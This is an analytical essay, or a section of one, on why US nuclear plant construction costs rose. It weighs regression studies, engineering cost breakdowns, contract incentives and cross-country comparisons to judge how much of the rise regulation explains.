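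### What the other studies found

By 1975, a team from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that the capital costs of nuclear plants were growing two to three times as fast as those of coal plants, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). The regression studies began with Mooz (1978), written at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. William Mooz repeated the analysis with more and better data in RAND's *A Second Cost Analysis of Light Water Reactor Power Plants*. Charles Komanoff, the economist Martin Zimmerman, and the team of Soon Paik and William Schriver did similar studies. The Energy Information Administration reviews their equations alongside its own.

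| Study | Reactors | Stand-in for regulation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooz, 1978 | 39 | Date of construction permit | Each later year adds $141 per kilowatt (1976 dollars) |
| RAND, 1979 | 55 | Date of construction permit | Each later year adds $140 per kilowatt (1978 dollars) |
| Paik and Schriver, 1980 | 65 | Yearly index of regulation | Costs rose 55% between 1967 and 1974 starts |
| Komanoff, 1981 | 46 | Total nuclear capacity | Each doubling of capacity adds 49% |
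| Zimmerman, 1982 | 41 | Time trend | Builders' and industry's experience lowers costs |

Paik and Schriver appear to measure regulation most directly. They estimate that costs would have risen by 69 percent, rather than 55, if engineers had neither learned from earlier designs nor built larger plants. But their index has the same value for every plant in a given year, so its effect is hard to distinguish from a general time trend. Their sample also includes only reactors finished or expected before 1981, which leaves out the most expensive ones.

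Komanoff argued that rules multiplied because a growing industry itself generates pressure for new standards. If so, total nuclear capacity should predict costs better than the date does, and in his data it did, slightly. Doan Phung, in *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs*, questioned whether the model took enough account of politics. In The Christian Science Monitor's *King Coal*, a spokesman for the industry's trade association replied to Komanoff in 1981 that construction costs would level off. Most of the reactors due in service in 1985 and 1986 cost more than $2,000 per kilowatt in 1982 prices, so Komanoff was right that costs would keep rising, though not necessarily about the cause.

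Zimmerman found that each builder learned from its own completed plants and, to a lesser extent, from other builders' plants. In his results a larger industry lowers costs, while in Komanoff's it raises them. They probably differ because of how the two set up their equations. Komanoff used capacity in place of a time trend, so his capacity term picked up the effects of everything that raised costs over time. Zimmerman included both a time trend and the industry's experience, but these rose together so closely that, as the agency points out, a regression cannot reliably separate their effects on cost.

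None of these equations has a term for contested hearings or interventions. Mooz came closest, with a separate analysis of how long permits took. He found that reviews took four or five months longer for each year later a utility applied, but he did not record whether anyone had opposed the plant. In a later study of 34 reactors, Komanoff found costs about 15 percent higher at five projects that had received stop-work orders, though such orders need not involve opponents. If an intervenor persuaded the regulator to tighten a rule for every plant, the cost would appear in the time trend, along with the cost of rules that no intervenor had sought.

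Both Mooz and Komanoff found that plants in the Northeast cost more, by 28 percent in Komanoff's case. Opposition was strong in parts of the region, but the agency got the same results when it replaced the regions in its analysis with local wage rates, which suggests that higher wages explained much of the difference.

### What a time trend cannot separate

Suppose a regression finds that plant costs rose by 10 percent a year. Stricter rules might account for the whole increase, or they might add 4 percent a year while falling productivity and slower schedules add 3 percent each. Over seven years, rules would roughly double the cost in the first case but add only about 32 percent in the second. If all of these influences grew steadily, both explanations would predict the same cost for every plant in every year, so more data of the same kind would not show which was right.

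Replacing the date with a count of rules doesn't solve the problem. The number of regulatory guides grew nearly sevenfold between 1971 and 1978, or about 32 percent a year. If costs rose by 10 percent a year over the same period, a regression would give a cost increase of about 0.35 percent for each 1 percent increase in the number of guides. Anything else that grew by 32 percent a year would get the same figure, so it can't be taken as a measure of what regulation costs.

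A proper test of how regulation affected costs would compare plants that started at the same time under different rules. American data include few such plants because the AEC and the NRC applied their rules nationally.

Lead time causes a similar difficulty. In the agency's equation, starting eight years later doubles a plant's cost, and lengthening its schedule from 91 to 132 months adds another 57 percent. Together they imply that costs would rise to 3.2 times their original level, which covers most of the nearly fourfold increase. But a later start date does not in itself make a plant expensive, and neither does a long schedule if the same crew-hours are spread over more months. The agency suggests that delays left workers idle, forced builders to lay off and rehire people, hurt morale and exposed the plant to more rule changes, but it could not tell how much each mattered. The extra work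 that raises a plant's cost also lengthens its schedule, since a plant with twice as much cable takes longer to build.

The lead-time coefficient therefore should not be treated as the saving from faster licensing. The same problem affects *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform*, a later study by the economist E. Ray Canterbery, which was meant to inform proposals to approve designs and sites in advance and combine the two licences. The model adjusts each plant's cost for local wages and prices, then relates it to experience and the length of construction. Canterbery acknowledges that an unusually long project may simply have had an incompetent team. To the extent that this is true, the apparent savings from shorter schedules would require better managers rather than faster licensing.

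### Inflation, interest rates and demand

Some rival explanations are easier to check. The Energy Information Administration adjusted for inflation using an index of power plant construction prices, so higher wages and steel prices cannot explain the rise in overnight cost. Interest cannot explain it directly either, because overnight cost excludes interest.

Utility accounts add together dollars from different years without adjusting for inflation. In those accounts, costs rose by about $2,500 per kilowatt between the 1966–67 and 1974–75 groups of plants, and about $1,700 of this came from financing charges and price rises during construction. In constant 1982 dollars, the increase was about $2,400, of which $1,800 was overnight cost. After correcting for inflation, most of the increase therefore appears to come from the amount of work and material that went into each plant, rather than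 from slow construction and high interest rates, as the accounts suggest.

The difference arises because borrowing in the 1970s was cheaper than it looked. In five of the years between 1971 and 1981, the rate utilities used to calculate financing charges was lower than inflation. After 1981 real rates were high, which added most to the cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, because they had several years of accumulated spending to finance.

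High interest and weak demand could still have raised overnight costs indirectly, by leading owners to slow the work. The agency looked for figures on the growth in demand that each utility expected, but could not get them for all its plants. The 1983 study for the Electric Power Research Institute, which found that deliberate postponement added little to lead times, offers a rough substitute. In its case studies, construction ran an average of 43 months late, and 22 percent of that delay, or between nine and ten months, was deliberate. Taking that much off a 132-month schedule would lower overnight cost by only about 9 percent according to the agency's equation, even if lead time caused the whole of the difference associated with it. (Owners may also have slowed work without recording it as a decision.)

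### Larger reactors

Utilities ordered bigger reactors because they expected each kilowatt to cost less. The studies suggest that longer construction times more than cancelled the savings from size. The agency estimated that doubling a reactor's size would cut its cost per kilowatt by about a third if the lead time stayed the same. But a reactor twice as large took about 66 percent longer to build, and the longer schedule was associated with an 85 percent higher cost, for a net increase of about a quarter in the cost per kilowatt.

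Two of the three main contributors to the agency's report later studied the question again. Cantor and Hewlett (1988), in *The economics of nuclear power*, found an even larger direct saving, which Canterbery reports as 47 percent for each doubling of size, but longer construction again offset most of it. Krautmann and Solow (1988), in *Economies of Scale in Nuclear Power Generation*, also concluded that bigger reactors were unlikely to make nuclear power cheaper, though they found an advantage in putting several units on one site.

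The industry itself chose to build larger reactors, but the cost of that choice is hard to separate from the cost of regulation. Larger plants were harder to manage and took longer to build, which exposed them to more rule changes. The Cato Institute's *Can Nuclear Power Compete?* notes that utilities used cost-plus contracts, which pay the builder's expenses and a fee, partly because nobody could specify the work for ever-larger, non-standard designs in advance. These contracts also protected builders against changes in the NRC's rules and gave them little reason to economise.

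### Where the attributions diverge

The studies all found that costs rose much faster than inflation and that repeating a design on the same site saved money. They differ in how much of the increase they attribute to regulation rather than to the builders.

The National Regulatory Research Institute's *Construction Cost Overruns in Electric Utilities* (1980), written for state utility regulators, gives the most weight to regulation. It estimates that unexpected inflation and interest accounted for little more than a third of a typical overrun and attributes the rest "in one way or another" to changing safety requirements. Because the rest is simply what inflation and interest don't explain, it may include the effects of bad management and poor estimates. The institute's figures for avoidable cost are much smaller. It estimates that equally strict but more stable rules might have saved up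 to 10 percent of a plant's cost, and better management 4 to 8 percent at some plants. If these estimates are right, much of the increase paid for equipment that regulators wanted, such as earthquake protection and better emergency cooling, and more predictable regulation would not have avoided it.

Canterbery cites other researchers who also emphasise regulation, attributing a jump in costs between plants from the period up to 1971 and later plants to an abrupt change in the rules. In its case studies, the Electric Power Research Institute attributes 53 percent of construction delay to redesign and rework, which includes work caused by regulators' new requirements and by contractors' mistakes.

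The evidence on management is inconsistent. In the Energy Information Administration's sample, utilities that ran their own construction had much lower costs, but mainly because of two companies, Duke Power and Commonwealth Edison. In Komanoff's 1981 sample, the six plants that utilities had designed and built themselves cost more than the other forty. The agency also found that experienced outside contractors built no more cheaply than new ones. This may be because, as Zimmerman had suggested, experienced contractors keep what they save as profit, whereas regulators would make a utility pass the savings on to its customers.

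The agency concluded that it could not separate the cost of poor management from the cost of new rules using its data. It said researchers would have to find out from each reactor's construction history why designs changed and why crews had to redo finished work.

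## Engineering accounts of where the money went

Regressions compare whole plants, so they cannot show which parts of a plant became more expensive. Engineers can identify those parts by pricing a typical reactor item by item in two different years. This gives much more detail, but it still doesn't show why costs rose, and people who accept the same figures disagree about how much of the increase to blame on regulation.

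### How a bottom-up account works

Most of this work on American reactors relies on the Energy Economic Data Base, which an engineering contractor compiled for the Department of Energy and last updated in 1988. Its estimates are for model plants rather than any one utility's actual spending. United Engineers and Constructors' *Phase 9 update (1987) report for the Energy Economic Data Base Program* explains that they are meant to represent American construction experience at the time.

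The estimates separate direct costs, which are materials, equipment and the labour to install them, from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings. To find an item's share of a cost increase, an analyst divides the rise in that item's cost by the rise in the plant's total cost. If the plant's cost rose by $100 million and the cost of its pumps rose by $5 million, the pumps account for 5 percent of the increase.

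The next step is to split an item's cost into quantities, prices, wages and productivity. For concrete, the formula is:

cost = volume × (price of materials + hourly wage ÷ volume placed per hour)

Suppose that a later plant needs more concrete and its workers place it more slowly:

| | Earlier plant | Later plant |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1,000 cubic metres | 1,200 cubic metres |
| Materials, per cubic metre | $100 | $100 |
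| Hourly wage | $20 | $20 |
| Placed per worker-hour | 0.2 cubic metres | 0.1 cubic metres |
| Total cost | $200,000 | $360,000 |

Slower work alone would have added $100,000, and the larger volume alone $40,000. The other $20,000 comes from the two combined, because the slower workers also had more concrete to place. A standard method using logarithms attributes about $111,000 of the total increase to productivity and $49,000 to volume. The calculation does not explain why the work was slower.

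### The increase from 1976 to 1987

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divided a common Westinghouse plant design into 61 items and compared cost estimates for 1976 and 1987. The modelled reactor was the same in both years. Indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The largest contributions came from engineering at the contractors' home offices, supervision on site, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

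Separate figures from the same contractor also point to labour. Between 1976 and 1988, labour costs rose by 18.7 percent a year and material costs by 7.7 percent, while general inflation averaged 5.5 percent. At those rates, labour costs roughly quadrupled in real terms over the twelve years, while material costs rose by a little over a quarter. More than half of the labour cost was for professionals such as engineers, supervisors and inspectors.

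Eash-Gates and colleagues also tested the common expectation that later copies of a design cost less. Under one international guideline, the expected saving is 6 percent each time the total capacity built to a design doubles. But across 107 American plants of all designs, costs rose 115 percent with each doubling of the industry's capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four most widely built designs, and the first plant was the cheapest in three of them.

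Repetition may still have saved money. Later copies were started when every kind of reactor was becoming more expensive, and plants with the same reactor often differed in other ways. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite an earlier study by Berthélemy and Rangel, which found that standardisation lowered costs in the United States and France. Any such savings in the United States were smaller than the cost increases from other causes.

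### The containment building and falling productivity

Eash-Gates and colleagues looked for causes of rising costs in the containment building, because its simple shape let them take dimensions from published drawings. The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and about 80 percent of the increase came after 1987.

Before 1987 the design did not change, but workers installed steel 40 percent more slowly and concrete 50 percent more slowly. The 2017 figures are for the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse reactor then under construction at Vogtle in Georgia. Its designers separated the steel shell from the surrounding concrete so that air could flow between them and cool the reactor without pumps. Each layer then had to stand on its own, and the steel became five times as thick. The thicker steel contributed more than any other single factor to the cost increase after 1987.

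Productivity fell across American construction in these decades, but it fell five or six times as fast at nuclear sites, with an abrupt drop between 1979 and 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident. At Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a South Carolina project that its owners abandoned in 2017, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's estimating guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. The often-quoted figure of thirteen is the worst case in that comparison. It partly reflects how optimistic the guidelines were, and does not mean that productivity fell to a thirteenth of its earlier level.

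### The share assigned to safety regulation

Eash-Gates and colleagues assign about 30 percent of the increase in the containment building's direct cost to safety regulation. They reach this figure by sorting the changes in their cost formula into broader causes:

| Cause | What it covers | Share of the increase, 1976–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | New designs and methods that took long work away from the site | About 30% |
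| Safety-related interference | NRC and other safety staff interrupting or slowing work on site | About 30% |
| "Worsening despite doing" | Other declines in workers' performance, for example from low morale or missing tools | About 40% |

The researchers used patents, journal papers and engineering knowledge to decide which causes explained each change, and did not time the interruptions themselves. For example, they divided the fall in productivity before 1987 among all three causes, partly because the NRC began stationing inspectors at construction sites in that period. The 30 percent is therefore an informed judgement about what caused a measured slowdown.

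The estimate could understate regulation's total effect, because the researchers count some of the work of meeting the NRC's quality assurance rules as research and development, and they acknowledge that safety also influenced the new design. It could overstate the effect if the slowdown they blame on inspectors had other causes.

The figure also covers only the containment's direct costs, which were 3 to 4 percent of the total in 1976 and 1987, and leaves out the indirect costs behind most of the earlier increase. *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* (Chandler, 2020), an article from the researchers' own university, lists safety rules as one of many factors.

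### How a rule becomes labour cost

Pipe supports show how a safety requirement can add a lot of labour and very little material. In the spring of 1978, the owner of Millstone 1 in Connecticut found that supports for safety equipment had failed. Workers often fix such supports to concrete with a steel plate and expansion bolts. In March 1979 the NRC issued a bulletin, *Pipe Support Base Plate Designs Using Concrete Expansion Anchor Bolts* (1979). A June revision, *IE Bulletin No. 79-02* (1979), applied to plants under construction and to working plants, including those licensed before the NRC had detailed earthquake rules.

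While following up these problems, NRC inspectors and plant owners found pipework that did not match the drawings engineers had used to calculate whether the pipes would survive an earthquake. A second bulletin, the NRC's *Seismic Analysis for As-Built Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979), told owners to compare the pipework with the drawings. The agency issued it on 2 July, revised it on 18 July and supplemented it on 15 August and 7 September, so owners had four documents to follow in ten weeks.

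An inspector compares each support with its drawing. If they differ, an engineer recalculates the forces and may redesign the support. For a redesign, one person draws the new version and another approves it while the crew waits or moves to another job. The crew then returns to replace the support, and an inspector checks the result.

Suppose four workers can install a support in two hours, or eight worker-hours. A change then makes each of them spend an hour moving to another job, an hour coming back and three hours refitting the support, which adds 20 worker-hours. Engineers, drafters and inspectors spend another 12 hours on the change. The support now takes 40 hours of work instead of eight, although it may contain the same amount of steel. A cost account records the professionals' 12 hours as an indirect cost and the crew's extra 20 as a fall in productivity of about 70 percent.

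Real changes could take much longer. Komanoff quotes a description of the procedure at Diablo Canyon when two components got in each other's way. At an ordinary power station, workers would have moved one of them. At Diablo Canyon they had to tag and record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing, which took days or weeks. There were thousands of such changes.

The accounts would record the 40 hours in the same way if the engineer's first drawing had been wrong. Even in the real case, responsibility is mixed. The second bulletin created a great deal of work because builders had not followed their own drawings.

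### Regulation at one remove or poor management?

In *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, construction writer Brian Potter attributes much of the indirect cost to regulation. He argues that constantly changing rules forced builders to redesign plants, redo finished work and employ more professionals to manage the disruption. Quality assurance raised costs further because builders had to document the history of each component. He cites an estimate that quality control makes up 23 percent of the cost of nuclear concrete and 41 percent of the cost of structural steel. The reinforcing bars are the same as in ordinary buildings, so the extra money pays for testing and records. Many manufacturers avoid the nuclear market because of this paperwork, which reduces competition and raises prices further.

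Devanney, the critic of ALARA, goes further and claims in *Stage 2 nuclear powers economics* that the labour cost of paperwork is more than double that of "real labor". Potter is more cautious about blaming radiation rules in particular, noting that the US Navy also follows ALARA and has often kept its nuclear shipbuilding on budget.

The contractor that compiled the cost estimates supports much of Potter's account. In 1988 it attributed most of the increase to work that builders did to satisfy "accountability type requirements", such as reviews, inspections and equipment testing. Its list of causes begins with the growth of safety rules and standards, but also includes owners' reactions to them and starting construction too soon after engineering. The contractor had an interest in this explanation because the main alternative was to blame firms like itself.

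Potter overstates one piece of evidence. He says Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute at least 30 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1988 to regulation, which readers would take to mean the cost of the whole plant. Their figure is for the direct cost of one building over four decades.

Other writers put more weight on management and unfinished designs. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020) cites an estimate that indirect costs make up 53 percent of engineering and construction costs, and concludes that the main problem is how companies organise projects. Its evidence comes largely from recent reactors, but older plants had similar problems. Construction of Comanche Peak and the South Texas Project began before engineers had finished 20 percent of the design, according to the Texas Observer (1987). At Comanche Peak, the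 documents for installing one pipe or hanger could include up to 32 revisions.

Poor design and late components can produce the same indirect costs as a new regulation. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) points out that when such problems delay a project, the owner keeps paying every day for engineers, supervisors and rented cranes.

A better test is to compare plants that faced the same national rules. For 1987, the database has one model plant that represents typical American experience and another that represents the cheapest group then entering service. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, give figures for both, from which the following breakdown comes:

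| 1987 dollars | Cheaper plant | Typical plant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $904 million | $1,186 million | $282 million |
| Indirect costs | $552 million | $1,343 million | $791 million |
| Overnight cost | $1,456 million | $2,529 million | $1,073 million |
| Construction time | 72 months | 98 months | 26 months |

Indirect costs account for 74 percent of the cost difference between cheaper and more expensive plants that opened under the same rules, almost the same as their 72 percent share of the increase between 1976 and 1987. A large rise in indirect costs therefore does not by itself show that regulation was the cause. The comparison is imperfect because the cheaper plants, like St. Lucie 2, may have started later and avoided some of the changes that disrupted the others.

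The comparison also does not rule out a burden that every plant shared. Indirect costs were 38 percent of the total even at the cheaper plant. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* puts them at about 25 percent at the end of the 1970s, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

A survey of nuclear construction workers, published in 1980, gives another view of the problem. The workers estimated how many hours they lost in a 40-hour week:

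| Reason | Hours lost per week |
|---|---|
| Waiting for materials | 6.8 |
| Redoing work | 5.75 |
| Overcrowded work areas | 4.6 |
| Waiting for tools | 4.3 |
| Waiting for inspections | 2.6 |
| Conflicts with other crews | 3.5 |
| Waiting for instructions | 2.3 |

The lost time adds up to about 30 hours, or three-quarters of the working week. Inspections account for less than a tenth of it, while materials and tools, which are mainly the builder's responsibility, account for more than a third. But rule changes could have caused much of the rework, and could also have left crews without the right parts or crowded them into the same room. The survey is therefore strong evidence against blaming inspectors for most of the lost time, but much weaker evidence against blaming unstable rules.

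### Why builders had little reason to economise

A cost-plus contract can reward a builder for spending more. If the fee is 8 percent of expenses, a builder that spends an extra $50 million earns another $4 million. The builder may still want to protect its reputation, but it loses no money by hiring more supervisors or letting a crew wait.

The utility often had a similar incentive. State regulators traditionally set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs plus a return on the money it had invested. At a 10 percent return, a $1 billion plant would bring in $100 million a year for investors and a $2 billion plant $200 million. The larger sum would benefit existing shareholders only if the return exceeded what the utility paid to raise the money. The incentive also weakened when regulators began to exclude some costs from prices, as New York did with Shoreham, but by then many expensive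 plants were well into construction.

Changing rules helped spread cost-plus contracts. Komanoff argues that builders could not quote a firm price because nobody knew what the finished plant would have to contain. On this view, regulation raised costs both by adding requirements and by removing the pressure to meet them cheaply. But cost-plus contracts also suited utilities that wanted to start building before the design was ready.

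A fixed price moves the risk to the builder, who charges for accepting it. Devanney's example in *Where did the turnkey contracts go* is a South Korean company's fixed-price contract for reactors at Dukovany in the Czech Republic. The company charged $9,300 per kilowatt, although Devanney says it can build for less than $4,000 where rules are stable. He attributes the whole difference to regulatory uncertainty, but a builder working in a new country also faces different wages, suppliers and ground conditions, and will charge for those risks too.

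### Who causes overruns and who is paid for them

The money for an extra cost often goes to someone other than the party that caused it. If a designer sends out a faulty drawing, the owner may have to pay the designer to correct it, the factory for lost time and the construction crew for waiting. Lenders also collect more interest because the plant opens later.

Forsyth and colleagues built a model of this using the two 1987 plants. With interest at 4 percent, the typical plant cost $1.31 billion more than the cheaper one. They attribute 48 percent of the gap to rework, 30 percent to low productivity, 18 percent to financing and 4 percent to late deliveries. They then estimate who caused the extra cost and who received it:

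| Party | Share caused | Share received |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 30.7% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 12.9% |
| Lenders and investors | 0% | 18.2% |

The regulator's 22.2 percent depends heavily on two assumptions. Forsyth and colleagues first choose competence scores for the designers and subcontractors, which determine how much rework each group causes. They then attribute the remaining rework to starting construction with an unfinished design, and assign all of it to the regulator because the NRC often ordered changes in that period. They acknowledge that designers and managers would share the blame. If all of this remaining rework were assigned to those two groups instead, the regulator's share would fall to 5 percent or less.

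The competence scores affect the shares almost as much. When Forsyth and colleagues lower the subcontractors' score from medium-high to medium, the subcontractors' share rises to 38.2 percent. Under the model's equations, nearly all of that increase comes out of the regulator's share, which falls to about 10 percent.

The model also measures only the gap between two plants of the same year. That gap excludes equipment the rules required at both plants, so 22.2 percent is not an estimate of how much regulation contributed to the rise in costs since the 1960s. The model is more useful for comparing contracts. Under its fixed-price contract, subcontractors lose $61 million in profit because of other parties' mistakes, and equipment suppliers lose $22 million. Under cost-plus, they gain $5 million and $2 million respectively from the same mistakes, so they have little reason to sue or to prevent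 further mistakes.

In one such dispute at Vogtle, the contractors agreed to a fixed price for excavation, then billed the owners for another $58 million, saying the owners had given them wrong information about the site. The owners paid half, and the contractors sued for the rest.

Forsyth and colleagues recommend that owners employ enough of their own staff to see who caused each problem, whatever type of contract they use. They also suggest replacing fixed calendar deadlines with ones that depend on when earlier work finishes. For example, a subcontractor might earn a bonus for installing the containment roof within seven days of the walls being ready, so it would not lose the bonus if another firm finished the walls late.

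## Comparisons between countries

Other countries built similar reactors, often from American designs, under their own rules, so comparing costs across countries can help separate the effects of regulation from those of the technology. Costs did not rise as steeply everywhere, which suggests that the technology was not the only cause. The countries also differed in who built the reactors, who paid for them and how much say opponents had, so regulation may not explain all of the difference.

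### Costs in seven countries

Before 2016, most research on rising reactor costs covered only the United States and France. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) added Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. They collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors, 58 percent of all those built worldwide. They adjusted each country's costs for inflation in its own currency, then converted them to dollars at 2010 exchange rates.

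The United States had by far the steepest increase in reactor costs. In most of the other countries, costs rose more slowly, and in some periods they fell. Lovering and colleagues conclude that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

Pielke gives some of the figures in 2010 dollars. South Korea's first commercial reactor, Kori 1, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, while two reactors begun in 1997 cost about $1,690. In Japan, most commercial reactors begun before 1980 cost between $1,300 and $2,400, and later ones between $2,200 and $5,700. Japanese costs rose, then varied within the higher range instead of continuing to climb. France built 34 reactors of 900 megawatts, typically in 65 to 90 months, and their costs rose only modestly. Costs rose more when it moved to bigger, more complex designs.

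In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) calculated how costs in the same seven countries changed as the industry gained experience, and found that they switched from falling to rising in the late 1960s and 1970s. Because several countries shared this change, American events such as the Calvert Cliffs ruling cannot be the only cause. Other possible causes include the move to larger reactors, inflation, and regulators adopting one another's requirements.

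### The dispute over the data

Critics of the dataset objected most strongly to its use of overnight cost, which leaves out interest. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argue that nobody can build a reactor overnight and that long construction is one of the technology's main financial risks. They had written the earlier American and French studies that Lovering and colleagues considered too narrow, so they were also defending their own work.

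Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues make the same objection in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, using figures from the 2016 paper. Under reasonable assumptions, interest could make up 12 to 54 percent of a plant's upfront cost. Two reactors with an overnight cost of $2,000 per kilowatt could therefore cost their owners about $2,270 and $4,350 per kilowatt, but the dataset would list the same cost for both.

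Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that interest rates and financing vary so much between countries and decades that they would hide any trend in the cost of construction itself. Investors need to know the full cost, but the overnight cost is better for judging whether rules added work and equipment. It does miss most of the expense when a finished plant stands idle, as Seabrook did.

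The French figures are also doubtful. They come from the national audit office, which put the construction cost of the fleet at €73 billion. Koomey and colleagues say that this wrongly leaves out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs. They add that the state utility also reported €23 billion of interest, which brings the total to €106 billion. Leaving out the €10 billion understates the construction cost by about 12 percent. It would distort the cost trend only if the missing costs belonged mostly to the earlier or the later reactors, which is hard to check because the audit office published costs only for pairs of reactors.

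Koomey and colleagues also object to including small demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s, and the American turnkey plants that followed them. Costs fell in both groups, so including them makes the long-run record look better. But the cost of a reactor of a few dozen megawatts is a poor guide to the cost of a 1,000-megawatt one, and the turnkey plants were sold below cost. Without these early plants, the dataset shows costs rising in almost every country from the 1970s on, with South Korea as the only clear exception.

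The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and no outsider has audited them. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the paper gave the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places, and suspected that some were unfinished plants with estimated costs. They were probably right. The four newest reactors in the data, at about $1,760 to $2,060 per kilowatt, were not yet in commercial service when the paper appeared, and one of them, Shin-Hanul 1, did not enter service until 2022. The long decline before them does not depend on these estimates, but it does depend on the utility's accounts. (Koomey and colleagues also complained that nobody could check the dataset, which the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* now offers for download.)

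Gilbert and colleagues measure cost escalation differently, as the gap between a plant's budget and its final cost. In their sample of 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97 percent went over budget, and the median overrun was 65 percent. This shows that planners across these countries were too optimistic. It is also consistent with the finding that matters most for the argument about regulation, that costs rose much faster in some countries than in others.

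### Rules that become part of the design

Ted Nordhaus, one of the dataset's compilers, founded the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power. In 2016 he wrote for the institute that cost trends seemed to depend on policies, institutions and perhaps national engineering cultures. He was more definite in the institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024), arguing that writers who blame a lack of standard designs are avoiding the larger problem.

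Nordhaus sees two jumps in American reactor costs, one in the early 1970s and one in the early 1980s, each after a major revision of the rules. He says that reactors completed after the post-Calvert Cliffs changes took over two years longer to build and cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones. His evidence for the second jump is the high cost of plants finished after the Three Mile Island accident. Both comparisons group plants by completion date, so they mix the effect of new rules with the effect of starting construction later.

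Nordhaus points out that costs rose with each new class of French reactor, although one state utility ordered them all. The latest class, the EPR, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and he expects it to need about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. He thinks the cost of regulation comes mainly from equipment like this rather than from paperwork or hearings.

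If Nordhaus is right, safety rules could raise costs even in a country with standard designs and few legal challenges. But Grubler's theory that reactors cost more as they become more complex would also explain the rise in French costs. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing who asked for the second containment and why, which can't be learned from construction costs. Nordhaus also links features like the second containment to an exaggerated fear of small radiation doses, although their main purpose is to prevent or contain a serious accident.

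### France, South Korea and China

China was not in the 2016 dataset, but it has since become the most important case because it is building more reactors than any other country. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025; published as a comment in Nature under the title *China reins in the spiralling construction costs of nuclear power*) uses Chinese costs compiled from public sources. It reports that overnight costs in China halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly stable, while costs between the 1960s and the 2000s rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France.

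| | France | South Korea | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost | At least doubled | Fell by 40 to 50% | Halved, then stable | Rose about tenfold |
| Designs | Series of 34, 20 and 4 reactors, then the EPR | Nine imports of three designs, then a standard one | Imports, then mostly two domestic models, then newer ones | A few reactor types in plants that differed widely |
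| Owners | One state utility | One state-controlled utility | A few state companies | Dozens of utilities, mostly private |
| Finance | State-backed borrowing | State-backed borrowing | Cheap state loans and stable electricity prices | Private investors, repaid by customers |
| Public access | Public inquiries, but no trial-type hearing | Very little before democracy in 1987, then local consultation | Consultation on environmental reports | Trial-type hearings and appeals to the courts |
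| Yearly dose limit for workers | 2 rem | 5 rem, and 10 over five years | 2 rem on average over five years | 5 rem |

The first five rows fit the common view that a strong state can build reactors cheaply. The last row fits less well with the idea that the United States had the strictest rules, at least on paper, because the US radiation dose limit for workers is the loosest of the four. The figures for the other three countries come partly from a list by ORSIF, a group concerned with radiation safety in medicine. A dose limit is weak evidence of how strict a country's rules are for pumps, cables or earthquakes, and no common scale exists for comparing those rules.

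Reactor costs rose in France even though it had a single state utility, long runs of the same design and no trial-type hearings. These conditions may have slowed the increase. South Korea had similar advantages, and its costs fell, perhaps partly because it began by buying large, already developed reactors and so avoided paying for early experiments. Nordhaus doubts that standardisation can be separated from ownership, because a single state-owned buyer can decide to order the same reactor again.

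Liu and colleagues mainly credit Chinese manufacturers for the fall in costs. China first imported reactors and made only simple components. From about 2005 it learned to make complex safety equipment, while building about 30 reactors of two domestic models. Some Chinese parts, such as tubes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones, and plants with a larger share of domestic parts were cheaper. But that share rose over time, as did the experience of China's builders, so the correlation has the same weakness as the time trends in the American studies.

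Liu, the article's lead author, is more cautious in *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* (2025), which calls the evidence "very mixed". The savings came mostly from the first few units, and building more of the same design did not keep lowering costs. China's recent move to more advanced reactors has pushed costs up again. Liu also says the data cannot show how much of the savings came from wages, scale, cheap finance or hidden subsidies.

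### Does ALARA make reactors expensive everywhere?

Countries that follow ALARA have built reactors at very different costs, so comparing them is a simple way to test the claim that the principle itself makes reactors unaffordable. ALARA is part of the international system of radiation protection. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the United States, France, South Korea and China have all joined, requires each country to keep radiation doses from its nuclear plants as low as reasonably achievable.

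South Korea nevertheless reported costs of around $2,000 per kilowatt for its newest reactors, and several Chinese plants cost about the same or less. These figures would have to be far too low to hide a cost increase like the one in the United States. A legal duty to follow ALARA is therefore not enough to make reactors unaffordable. The comparison is also evidence against Devanney's stronger claim that regulators will keep demanding more until nuclear power has lost any price advantage.

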